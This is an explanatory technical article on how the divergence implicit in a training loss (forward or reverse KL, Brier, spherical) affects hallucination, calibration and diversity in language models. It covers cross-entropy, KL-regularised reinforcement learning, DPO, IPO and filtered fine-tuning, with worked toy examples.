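# How the divergence behind a training loss shapes hallucination, calibration and diversity in language models

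## What does a loss function penalise, and what is a divergence?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. A loss function is a formula that turns the model's output on each training example into a penalty, and developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower that penalty. The usual loss for learning from text is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. Later stages of training use objectives based on people's judgments of answers or on automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

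No model fits its target perfectly, so the loss also determines which errors are penalised most. Two models can be equally far from the data by one measure but at very different distances by another, and they can fail in different ways. For example, one might invent facts while the other is accurate but repeats the same few answers. A divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from a target distribution. It is zero when the two are equal, and it generally changes if they swap places. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

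### A distribution over strings

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole string is the product of these:

q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

So the model defines a probability for every possible string without listing them all. To generate text, software draws one token from the model's next-token probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

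Let p be the distribution that the data come from and q the model's distribution. In a simplified example, a corpus continues the sentence "One of Jupiter's moons is" with Europa half the time, Ganymede 30% of the time, Callisto 20% of the time, and never with Titan, which orbits Saturn. Then p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0), and the fourth outcome is false.

We can compare two faulty models. The spreading model, q = (0.4, 0.24, 0.16, 0.2), moves a fifth of the probability from the true answers to Titan, so it gives a false answer one time in five. The dropping model, q = (0.625, 0.375, 0, 0), is always right, but it never produces Callisto, which is also a true answer. Total variation, half the summed absolute difference between p and q, is 0.2 for both, so by that measure they are equally bad.

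### Proper scoring rules

The theory of such penalties comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster quotes a distribution q, outcome i happens, and the forecaster pays a penalty ℓ(q, i). As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not game, in 1950. If outcomes really follow p, the average penalty for quoting q is

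L(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ℓ(q, i).

The rule ℓ is proper if no q gives a lower average than q = p, and strictly proper if every other q gives a higher one.

Many natural rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is qᵢ, the probability they gave to the outcome that happened. In the toy case, an honest forecaster who quotes p scores 0.38 on average, the dropping model scores 0.425, and a forecaster who puts all the probability on Europa scores 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss this "linear score" as an example of an appealing but improper rule. They also cover the rule that gives 1 if the top-ranked outcome happens and 0 otherwise. That rule is proper, but other forecasts can tie with the honest one. Europa ranks first in p and in both faulty models, so all three score 0.5 on average.

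The step from a rule to a divergence is a subtraction. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, write it as

D(p, q) = L(p, q) − L(p, p),

the average penalty for quoting q minus the penalty that even a perfect forecaster pays. For a proper rule this is never negative. For a strictly proper one it is zero only at q = p.

There is a geometric picture behind this, which goes back to John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. Hold q fixed and let p vary. L(p, q) is then linear in p, a flat plane over the space of distributions. The perfect forecaster's penalty, H(p) = L(p, p), is the lowest of all these planes at each point, and the lower edge of a set of planes is a concave surface. The plane for a given q touches the surface at p = q, and D(p, q) is the height of that plane above the surface at p. It also works backwards. Start from any strictly concave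 and smooth H, take its tangent planes, and a strictly proper rule drops out:

ℓ(q, i) = H(q) + ∂H/∂qᵢ − Σ qⱼ ∂H/∂qⱼ.

For instance, if H(q) = 1 − Σ qⱼ², the derivative is −2qᵢ and the formula gives 1 − 2qᵢ + Σ qⱼ², which is Brier's penalty. Gneiting and Raftery prove the general version. Mathematicians call a gap between a curved surface and its tangent a Bregman divergence. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on tuning models from human preferences, relies on the same correspondence, in which every proper loss has a Bregman divergence and vice versa.

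Three rules matter most for language models. Here ‖q‖ is the square root of Σ qⱼ².

| Rule | Penalty when i happens | Divergence D(p, q) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −log qᵢ | Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ), the forward KL |
| Brier | 1 − 2qᵢ + Σ qⱼ² | Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)², the squared distance |
| Spherical | −qᵢ / ‖q‖ | ‖p‖ − Σ pⱼqⱼ / ‖q‖ |

Cross-entropy is the logarithmic penalty averaged over the data. Its minimum, H(p), is the Shannon entropy of the data, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero. For a given p, the spherical divergence depends on q only through the angle between p and q as vectors. Unlike the Brier and spherical penalties, the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

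### What the two faulty models cost

| Measure | Spreading | Dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q), in nats | 0.223 | infinite |
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), in nats | infinite | 0.223 |
| Squared distance (Brier) | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| Spherical regret | 0.045 | 0.033 |

(A nat is the unit of information that comes with natural logarithms.)

The spreading model gives each true answer 0.8 of the probability it should have, so the true answers' terms in the forward KL sum to log(1/0.8) = 0.223. Titan's term is zero because Titan never occurs in the data and so has zero weight. The false answer therefore raises the forward KL only by taking probability from the true ones. The forward KL would be 0.223 whether the lost fifth went to one plausible falsehood or to gibberish. Reverse KL, Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ), weights each term by the model's own probability instead.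 The dropping model gives Callisto no probability, so Callisto adds nothing to its reverse KL, but any probability on Titan would make the reverse KL infinite.

The infinities are idealised, since a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability. If the dropping model gave Callisto a probability of one in a thousand, its forward KL would be 0.88 nats, and at one in a million it would be 2.26 nats. The penalty is severe, but it grows slowly as the probability falls, by 0.46 nats for each further factor of ten.

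The Brier and spherical scores both give finite penalties, but they rank the two errors differently. Compared with the other error, spreading is penalised slightly less by the Brier score's squared distance and clearly more by spherical regret. Knowing that a loss is bounded is therefore not enough to tell which error it tolerates.

The squared distance and the spherical regret also depend heavily on how the misplaced probability is divided, which matters for text because there are countless ways to be wrong. Suppose the spreading model shares its 0.2 among a thousand false moons rather than giving it all to Titan. Total variation and forward KL stay the same, but the squared distance falls from 0.055 to 0.015, and the spherical regret falls almost to zero, at about 0.00005. Something similar happens with omissions. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and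 colleagues (2024) consider a target with 0.901 on one label and 0.001 on each of 99 others. A model that puts everything on the first label misses almost a tenth of the target. The penalty for this is infinite under the logarithmic score, about 0.01 under Brier, and less than 0.0001 under the spherical score. They found that models trained with the bounded scores could more or less ignore the small labels, so they added a logarithmic term for labels given less than their target probability. In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten had criticised the logarithmic score for the opposite fault, that it is unbounded and overreacts to tiny changes in small probabilities. Both complaints seem fair, and both are about how strongly a score reacts to errors in small probabilities.

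Two rows of the table, reverse KL and total variation, do not come from any proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel note that among the f-divergences, a large family built from the ratio of two probabilities, only forward KL corresponds to one. This matters in practice because a proper score is an average over observed outcomes, so a corpus is enough to estimate it. Reverse KL contains the logarithm of p at whatever the model produces, which a corpus doesn't provide. Navas (2026) describes the same obstacle in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*. The reversed loss is usable when each observation is itself a full set of proportions, but it breaks down when the observation is a single category, because the formula then takes the logarithm of zero. Minimising reverse KL therefore requires a target whose probabilities a computer can evaluate, such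 as another model.

### Why text models use the logarithmic score

The logarithmic penalty is also unusual because it depends only on the probability assigned by the forecast to the outcome that happened. Statisticians call such a rule local. With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic penalty is essentially the only rule that is both local and proper, a result José Bernardo published in 1979.

Suppose the penalty is a smooth function s(qᵢ) of the probability assigned to the observed outcome. Properness requires that Σ pᵢ s(qᵢ), subject to the q's summing to 1, be lowest at q = p. At such a constrained minimum, pᵢ s′(pᵢ) must take the same value for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, any two probabilities that sum to less than 1 can occur in the same distribution, so t·s′(t) must be the same constant for all t. Only s(t) = −c log t + d satisfies that. The argument fails with two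 outcomes because 0.7 can only occur with 0.3, and in that case the Brier score is also proper.

For text, this is a nearly decisive reason to use the logarithmic score. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of length 100. Computing the Brier or spherical score requires summing qⱼ² over all of them, which no computer can do. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the string that appears in the corpus. That probability is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so adding up the scores of the tokens gives the score of the whole string.

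Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the other rules to one token at a time, where the sum has only as many terms as the vocabulary. A model that matches p at every step also matches p on whole strings, so the optimum is unchanged. However, the penalties for departing from p do change, because a sum of token-level Brier scores is a different rule from the Brier score of the string. Small token errors also accumulate. A model that puts 1% of its probability on impossible tokens at every step of a 100-token text has a total variation distance from p of 0.01 at each step and 0.63 over the whole string.

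*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) uses a looser definition of locality, in which the penalty can also depend on the probabilities of designated neighbours of the observed outcome. Other proper rules meet this definition, and they are useful because they can be computed when the forecast is known only up to a scale factor.

In statistics and machine learning, "score" can mean the penalty a scoring rule assigns, but it often refers to the gradient of the log density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Score matching, the method behind many image generators, trains a model to reproduce that gradient. The Hyvärinen score involves both meanings, since it is a proper scoring rule that uses the gradient of the log density to compute its penalty.

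### The rules differ only when the model falls short

Every strictly proper scoring rule has the same optimum, q = p, and forward KL, reverse KL and total variation reach zero only there. A model with enough capacity, enough data and perfect optimisation would therefore learn the same distribution under any of them. Savage concluded in 1971 that any criteria for distinguishing the rules "must arise out of departures of actual subjects from the ideal" (quoted in Machete, 2011, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*).

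Limited capacity is the simplest departure. Suppose a small model cannot distinguish Callisto from Titan and has to give both the same probability. Under forward KL, the best fit is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), which keeps all the true answers but gives a false one a tenth of the time. Under reverse KL, any probability on Titan makes the divergence infinite, so both moons get zero and the best fit is the dropping model. The Brier and spherical scores lead to the same compromise as forward KL, so not every limitation separates the proper rules. But if the spreading and dropping models were the only choices, the spreading model would do better on the logarithmic and Brier scores, and the dropping model on the spherical score. Dawid and colleagues state the general result that when the truth lies outside the family of available models, each rule leads to the member that minimises its own divergence.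 More data does not close the gap, because the gap comes from the family.

Machete examined whether different scoring rules favour cautious or bold forecasts. Suppose the true distribution is (0.7, 0.3), and two forecasts miss it by the same amount, a cautious (0.6, 0.4) and a bold (0.8, 0.2). The squared distance is 0.02 for both. Forward KL is 0.022 for the cautious forecast and 0.028 for the bold one, while spherical regret is 0.013 for the cautious forecast and 0.010 for the bold one. Machete proves that, with two outcomes and errors that mirror each other, the logarithmic score always favours the forecast with higher entropy, the spherical score favours the one with lower entropy, and the expected Brier score is the same for both.

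This difference has limits. The Brier score does distinguish the two moon models, which are not mirror images. Even with two outcomes, a slightly overconfident forecast beats a much too cautious one under the logarithmic score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also gives an example of rules ranking two forecast systems in opposite orders, but warns that none of the rules it compares generally favours wide or narrow forecasts.

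When data is limited and training is imperfect, losses with the same ideal answer can produce different models. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained language models to forecast real yes-or-no events, using as the reward one of five proper scoring rules that all have the same ideal answer. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at ranking events that happened above those that did not. Differences in overall accuracy were smaller. One might expect modest effects like these from the theory.

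### Hallucination, calibration and diversity

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model; some researchers prefer the word confabulation. A divergence compares two probability distributions and doesn't measure whether a statement is true. Titan counts as an error in the toy case because the corpus never contains it. If one page in fifty had made the mistake, p would include it, and a model with zero divergence would repeat it at the same rate.

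A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. About 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% should be correct. Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gets 42 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 20 of 40 right at 50% confidence, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

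The average penalty under a proper score splits into the uncertainty of the outcomes, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently), plus miscalibration. Navas shows that for the logarithmic and Brier scores, the miscalibration term is the rule's own divergence between the model's forecast and the frequency with which such forecasts come true. In the 90% bin above, this term is 0.154 nats under the logarithmic score and a squared distance of 0.08 under the Brier score. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a model that attached its overall accuracy to every answer would have no calibration error, but it would also have no discrimination. Gneiting and Raftery similarly describe long-run weather averages as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness.

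Entropy, the average of −log q over the model's own outputs, is a common measure of diversity. It is 1.03 nats for the moon data, 1.32 for the spreading model and 0.66 for the dropping model. Exponentiating these values gives the equivalent number of equally likely answers, about 2.8, 3.8 and 1.9. The spreading model has the highest entropy, but all of its extra variety comes from a falsehood, so higher entropy does not by itself make a model better.

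The other measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If samples are independent and each is correct with probability c, pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ, and researchers average it over a set of questions. When a question has one correct answer, pass@1 is the probability the model gives to that answer, which is the improper linear score again. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) treats a model's distribution over final answers as a forecast of the correct one and scores it with the Brier rule. This rule doubles the correct answer's probability and subtracts Σ qⱼ², the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers, which is larger when the distribution is more concentrated.

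A large k reveals differences between the models that a single sample can hide. If an examiner accepts any moon of Jupiter, the dropping model scores 1 at k = 1 and the spreading model scores 0.8, rising to 0.99 at k = 3. If the examiner accepts only Callisto, the spreading model scores 0.16 at k = 1 and 0.83 at k = 10, while the dropping model scores 0 at every k.

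## Which divergence does each way of training minimise?

Developers usually specify a loss on text, a reward or a comparison between two answers, and seldom mention a divergence. In most cases, some algebra is enough to derive both the divergence and its target from the training formula.

### Cross-entropy needs only samples

As the previous section explained, the average cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the data, H(p), plus the forward KL. The entropy does not depend on the model, so any change to q that lowers the average loss lowers forward KL by the same amount. The developer sees only the total and can't tell from the corpus alone how much of it is entropy. But the developer can still find the difference in forward KL between two models by subtracting one loss from the other, because H(p) cancels.

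*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) notes that if a target puts all its probability on one outcome, the KL divergence from that target to the model is −log q of that outcome. Each sentence in the corpus therefore acts as a separate target, and training doesn't require knowing the sentence's probability under p. Fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, works the same way with different data.

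### A corpus cannot supply reverse KL

Reverse KL, as noted earlier, does not come from any proper scoring rule. Comparing two models q and q′ shows why. Under any proper rule ℓ, the gap between their divergences is

D(p, q) − D(p, q′) = Σ pᵢ [ℓ(q, i) − ℓ(q′, i)],

because the perfect forecaster's penalty cancels. This is linear in p. If someone merges two corpora of equal size, the gap on the merged corpus must be the average of the gaps on the two parts. For reverse KL the gap contains −Σ (qᵢ − q′ᵢ) log pᵢ, which is not linear in p.

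A case with two outcomes shows the difference. Let q = (0.8, 0.2) and q′ = (0.5, 0.5). On a corpus with frequencies (0.9, 0.1), the reverse KL is 0.47 nats lower for q than for q′. On a second corpus of the same size with frequencies (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.19 nats higher for q. Averaged over the two corpora, it is 0.14 nats lower for q, but on the merged corpus, with frequencies (0.7, 0.3), it is only 0.06 nats lower. If reverse KL were an average over observed outcomes, these last two figures would be equal.

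*Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) shows that reverse KL takes the Bregman form, which proper scoring rules produce, when it is written in terms of log-probabilities instead of probabilities. But a corpus does not include the log-probabilities of its sentences under p. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, can use either direction of KL because the imitated model can supply them. Reinforcement learning builds its target from the reference model and the reward.

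### How a reward defines a target

Let q₀ be the reference model and r(y) the reward for answer y to a given prompt. The reward may come from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict people's judgments, or from an automatic check. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model, with strength β > 0:

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖q₀).

Writing out the KL term and dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise:

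−J(q)/β = Σ q(y) [log(q(y) / q₀(y)) − r(y)/β].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

−J(q)/β = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / [q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)]).

This already looks like a reverse KL, except that the expression in square brackets does not sum to 1 over all answers. Let Z be its sum, and define the target

p(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Then

−J(q)/β = KL(q‖p) − log Z.

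Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on q, so maximising J is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to p, the reference model "tilted" towards high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives this derivation. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) gives the version for verifiable rewards, crediting earlier work by Korbak and colleagues.

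Z is a sum over every possible answer, so no one can compute it, but training doesn't need it. The other quantities are easy to get, since the model produces an answer, the reference model assigns it a probability, and the reward model or checker scores it. Because the answers are sampled from q, an answer that q almost never produces has almost no effect on training, however good it is.

The identity applies to the training objective. Popular algorithms such as PPO and GRPO also limit the size of each update and work from small batches, so they may not reach the objective's exact optimum.

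This derivation has two KL divergences, the penalty KL(q‖q₀) and the resulting divergence from the target, KL(q‖p). Reversing the first does not reverse the second, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With the penalty KL(q₀‖q), the optimum is β q₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. They prove that the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. They also mention that some implementations of GRPO may have estimated the forward-KL penalty by accident.

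### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference model gives three answers the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The first is wrong and the other two are correct, and an automatic check gives rewards (0, 1, 1). At β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for the wrong answer and e² ≈ 7.39 for the correct ones. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.6, 2.22 and 0.74, which sum to Z = 3.56. Dividing by Z gives the target (0.17, 0.62, 0.21).

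As β goes to 0, the factor for correct answers grows without limit and the target approaches (0, 0.75, 0.25). This limit is the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. The second answer is three times as likely as the third at every β. Kruszewski and colleagues prove in general that the target converges to this limit.

| Model | Average reward | Objective J at β = 0.5 | KL(q‖p), in nats |
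|---|---|---|---|
| The target, (0.17, 0.62, 0.21) | 0.83 | 0.634 | 0 |
| Wrong answer removed, (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 1 | 0.542 | 0.185 |
| Third answer dropped, (0.21, 0.79, 0) | 0.79 | 0.518 | 0.233 |
| Reference model, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.469 |
| Second answer only, (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.398 | 0.473 |

In each row, J equals 0.634 minus half the reverse KL, as the derivation requires. The model that drops the third answer, which is correct, has an infinite forward KL to the target. On the training objective, it still scores well above the reference model, from which training started. The model that collapses onto one answer scores slightly below the reference model, because the penalty is fairly strong at β = 0.5.

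Kruszewski and colleagues note that some developers set β to exactly 0, which is different from letting it approach 0. The objective is then the average reward alone, and (0, 0.75, 0.25), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) all reach the maximum of 1. Because they tie, the outcome depends on the starting point and the optimiser.

### DPO combines two divergences

Preference data usually record which of two answers a person chose. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose answer a over answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward for an answer and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). In the older method, developers fit a reward model to the choices and then run reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does both in one step.

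It starts by solving the formula for the target for the reward:

r(y) = β log(p(y) / q₀(y)) + β log Z.

Only differences in reward affect choices, so log Z cancels. With the model q in place of p, the loss on a pair where a person chose a over b is

−log σ(βh), where h = log(q(a) / q₀(a)) − log(q(b) / q₀(b)).

The outer part of the DPO loss, −log σ, is the logarithmic score, a strictly proper scoring rule, applied to a forecast of which of two responses people will choose. DPO therefore minimises a forward KL, but between distributions over choices rather than responses, and recorded choices are enough to estimate it. The inner part, h, turns the language model into a forecaster of these choices, and its form comes from the reverse-KL penalty.

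In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the target gives h = 2 for the second answer against the first, so βh = 1 and the predicted rate at which people prefer the second answer is 73%. If people do prefer it at that rate, and are indifferent between the two correct answers, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with that reward. But DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and never samples from q during training, so it may fall short of the optimum in a different way.

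These parts can be changed separately. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the logarithmic loss on choices and changes only the penalty. With a forward-KL penalty, the reward implied by the model becomes −β q₀(y)/q(y) plus a constant, the same result as solving GX-Chen and colleagues' optimum for r. The method also covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrised relative of KL, but not total variation. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that any valid pair of reward and loss functions can be combined with any model of human choice in a broad class, including models in which people may decline to choose.

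Unlike a loss on whole distributions, a loss on pairs depends only on the ratio of q(a) to q(b), so it does not fix their total probability. Suppose the data compare only the first two of three answers. The model (0.02, 0.07, 0.91) has about the same ratio between those two as the target (0.17, 0.62, 0.21), so its DPO loss is about the same. Yet it has moved most of its probability to the third answer, which no one judged. Several groups have observed DPO lowering the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers during training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case where this happens because DPO wrongly extrapolates high rewards to answers outside the data.

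### What IPO's squared loss changes

The logarithmic loss on choices can also overwhelm the penalty. If every label in the data favours a over b, the best forecast is 100%, which requires h to be infinite and q(b) to be zero. The optimum is the same for every β, even though β is supposed to keep the model near the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point this out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree, if there are few of them. If people prefer a over b 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour a in 51% of cases. The older method may be less affected because in practice its reward model underfits and never reaches infinite rewards.

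Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the loss on each pair with

(h − 1/(2β))².

The IPO loss pulls h towards a finite value instead of pushing it ever higher, and a stronger penalty makes that value smaller. The loss squares an error in a log-ratio, so it differs from the Brier score, which uses the squared error in the forecast probability.

When there are only two answers and a share P of people prefer answer a, the optimal h is (2P − 1)/(2β) for IPO and log(P/(1 − P))/β for DPO. At P = 0.8, these are 0.3/β and 1.39/β. At P = 0.99, they are 0.49/β and 4.6/β. As P approaches 1, IPO's optimum approaches 0.5/β, while DPO's goes to infinity.

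IPO is also a reverse-KL method, judged by its exact optimum. In its derivation, the reward is the probability that an answer beats a random competitor, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose people always prefer a correct answer to the wrong one and are indifferent between the two correct ones. At β = 0.5, IPO's target is then (0.36, 0.48, 0.16), whereas DPO moves towards (0, 0.75, 0.25) for any β.

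Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a small experiment with three answers and one label for each pair, in which one answer won both of its comparisons. DPO put all the probability on that answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong. They did not test language models, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

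The random competitor makes IPO's target depend on the distribution that supplied the pairs. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, and also show that DPO's target does not depend on that distribution if the Bradley–Terry model holds. For three or more answers, they construct consistent preferences under which changing only the sampling can move the best answer anywhere from first to second-to-last in the model's ranking.

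### Filtered fine-tuning is forward KL

A simpler way to use an automatic check is to sample many answers from the reference model, discard the ones that fail, and fine-tune on the rest with cross-entropy. STaR and RAFT are well-known methods of this kind. In the three-answer example, about 600 of 1,000 samples are wrong, which leaves about 300 copies of the second answer and 100 of the third after filtering. These follow the distribution (0, 0.75, 0.25), so by the argument for ordinary text, training on them minimises forward KL to that filtered target.

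Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward has this same target distribution when β approaches 0. Only the direction of the divergence differs, and this changes which error is penalised less. A fine-tuned model with probabilities (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) is wrong a fifth of the time and has a forward KL of 0.22 nats, while a model that drops the third answer, with probabilities (0, 1, 0), has an infinite forward KL. Under reverse KL to the same target, the first model's divergence is infinite and the second's is 0.29 nats.

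Over many prompts, the loss is a forward KL weighted towards easy prompts, unless developers keep the same number of answers for each prompt. Otherwise, a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 90% of the time supplies nine times as many training examples as one it answers correctly 10% of the time.

Training on a model's own current samples can minimise forward KL instead of reverse KL. Kruszewski and colleagues describe an older method, KL-DPG, that minimises the same forward KL by weighting each sample from q by p(y)/q(y). If the third answer's probability has fallen to 0.01, it appears about once in 100 samples, but each appearance gets a weight of 25. Such large weights make training noisy, and Kruszewski and colleagues cap them in their own method, which generalises KL-DPG. But an improving model produces more correct answers to learn from than the reference model does, and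 fresh samples reduce the risk of overfitting a fixed pool.

In the table below, "tilted" means multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. The last column matters only when the model cannot match its target exactly, except in the rows where the objective does not determine the answer.

| Objective | Target | Divergence | Source of samples | Error that costs little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
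| Cross-entropy on text | Distribution of the data | Forward KL | Corpus | Some probability on falsehoods |
| Reward minus β KL(q‖q₀) | Tilted reference model | Reverse KL | Model in training | Dropping some good answers |
| Reward alone (β = 0) | Any mix of top-reward answers | None | Model in training | Dropping all top answers but one |
| DPO | Choice frequencies, which imply a tilted reference model | Forward KL on choices | Fixed set of pairs | Moving probability to answers outside the pairs |
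| IPO | Reference model tilted by win probability | Squared error in log-ratios | Fixed set of pairs | Moving probability to answers outside the pairs |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Reference model without wrong answers | Forward KL | Reference model, after the check | Some probability on wrong answers |
| KL-DPG with a check | Reference model without wrong answers | Forward KL | Model in training, reweighted | Some probability on wrong answers |

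## Does fitting text by cross-entropy force a model to hallucinate?

Cross-entropy penalizes probability on a false statement only because it leaves less for true ones. The penalty for falsehoods is therefore small, but this doesn't show that training must produce them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that it must, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that cross-entropy leads a base model to be calibrated, and that a calibrated model has to guess about facts its corpus lacks. The argument is strong for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, but much of it would apply to other losses too.

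### From generating to classifying

Every plausible string belongs either to V, the set of valid strings, or to E, the set of errors. Suppose the corpus contains no errors, so p puts all its probability on V. The model's error rate, err = q(E), is the probability that it generates a string from E.

Kalai and colleagues compare generation with a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings are samples from p, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. Any language model can take the test if we say that it accepts a string when q(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let A be the set of strings it accepts and err_iiv the share of test strings it misjudges. Then

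err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ, where δ = |q(A) − p(A)|.

The proof is short. The model misjudges valid strings outside A and errors inside A, and each half of the test counts equally, so

2·err_iiv = p(outside A) + |E ∩ A|/|E|.

Every error inside A has more than 1/|E| of the model's probability, so the last term is at most q(E ∩ A). By the definition of δ, p(outside A) is at most q(outside A) + δ. Valid strings outside A each have at most 1/|E| of the model's probability, or at most |V|/|E| in total, and everything else the model generates outside A is an error. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

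Suppose there are 1,000 people whose birthdays come up equally often, always in the same format. There are then 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 0.003. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and the other 200 were missing from its corpus. If it gives each person a thousandth of its probability and, for those 200 people, spreads that share evenly over 365 dates, it states a false birthday 19.9% of the time. In the test it rejects the 200 true birthdays it never saw and makes no other mistake, so err_iiv is 0.1. Since δ is zero, the bound is 19.7%.

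The inequality holds for any q, regardless of the loss or method used to produce it. It is informative only when each right answer has many wrong alternatives, because otherwise |V|/|E| is large.

### Facts that appear once

A developer can't count the facts that a corpus lacks, but can estimate their total probability with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If you remove one example at random from the corpus, the chance that the remaining examples don't contain its fact is the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once. This share, the singleton rate, therefore estimates the probability that the next piece of text will state a fact the corpus lacks. The expected errors are about these missing facts. A model may well have memorised the facts that appear once.

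Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first connected this estimate to hallucination. The 2025 version adds questions and lets "I don't know" count as a valid answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to err on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full bound for N training examples, which holds with 99% probability, is

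err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, the second term is about 0.005. The third is 0.12 with a million examples and 0.015 with 100 million. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must therefore be at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues give a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so there is little room to improve the bound.

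The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent, so learning one doesn't help a model predict another. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but arithmetic and grammar don't. For example, a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

### Where cross-entropy comes in

The loss affects the lower bound only through δ. If the model in the example never mentioned the 200 people, it would state no false birthdays, but it would put all its probability on strings that have only 80% of the probability under p. Then δ would be 0.2, and the lower bound would drop below zero. We still need to explain why training should avoid this.

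Multiply the model's probabilities by exp(a·f(x)), where f is any function of the string, and rescale them to sum to 1. The cross-entropy becomes

L(a) = L(0) − a·(average of f under p) + log(average of exp(a·f) under q),

and its slope at a = 0 is the average of f under q minus the average of f under p. Let f be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The slope is then q(A) − p(A), and its size is δ. This is the case that Kalai and colleagues use. If δ is not zero, the model could lower its loss by moving some probability into or out of A, so it has not reached a local optimum. The only condition is that the model can make such a shift, at least approximately.

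In the birthday example, the model could reduce statements about the 200 people from 20% to 1% of all its statements. It would then state almost no false birthdays, but its cross-entropy would rise by 0.43 nats per statement.

The loss here is the average over new text from p. A model that only reproduces its corpus makes no errors and has a very low training loss, but its δ is also 0.2 and its loss on new text is infinite. The argument therefore assumes that training generalises. A small δ is also a weak kind of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that a uniform distribution over all strings has δ = 0, though it encodes nothing about the language.

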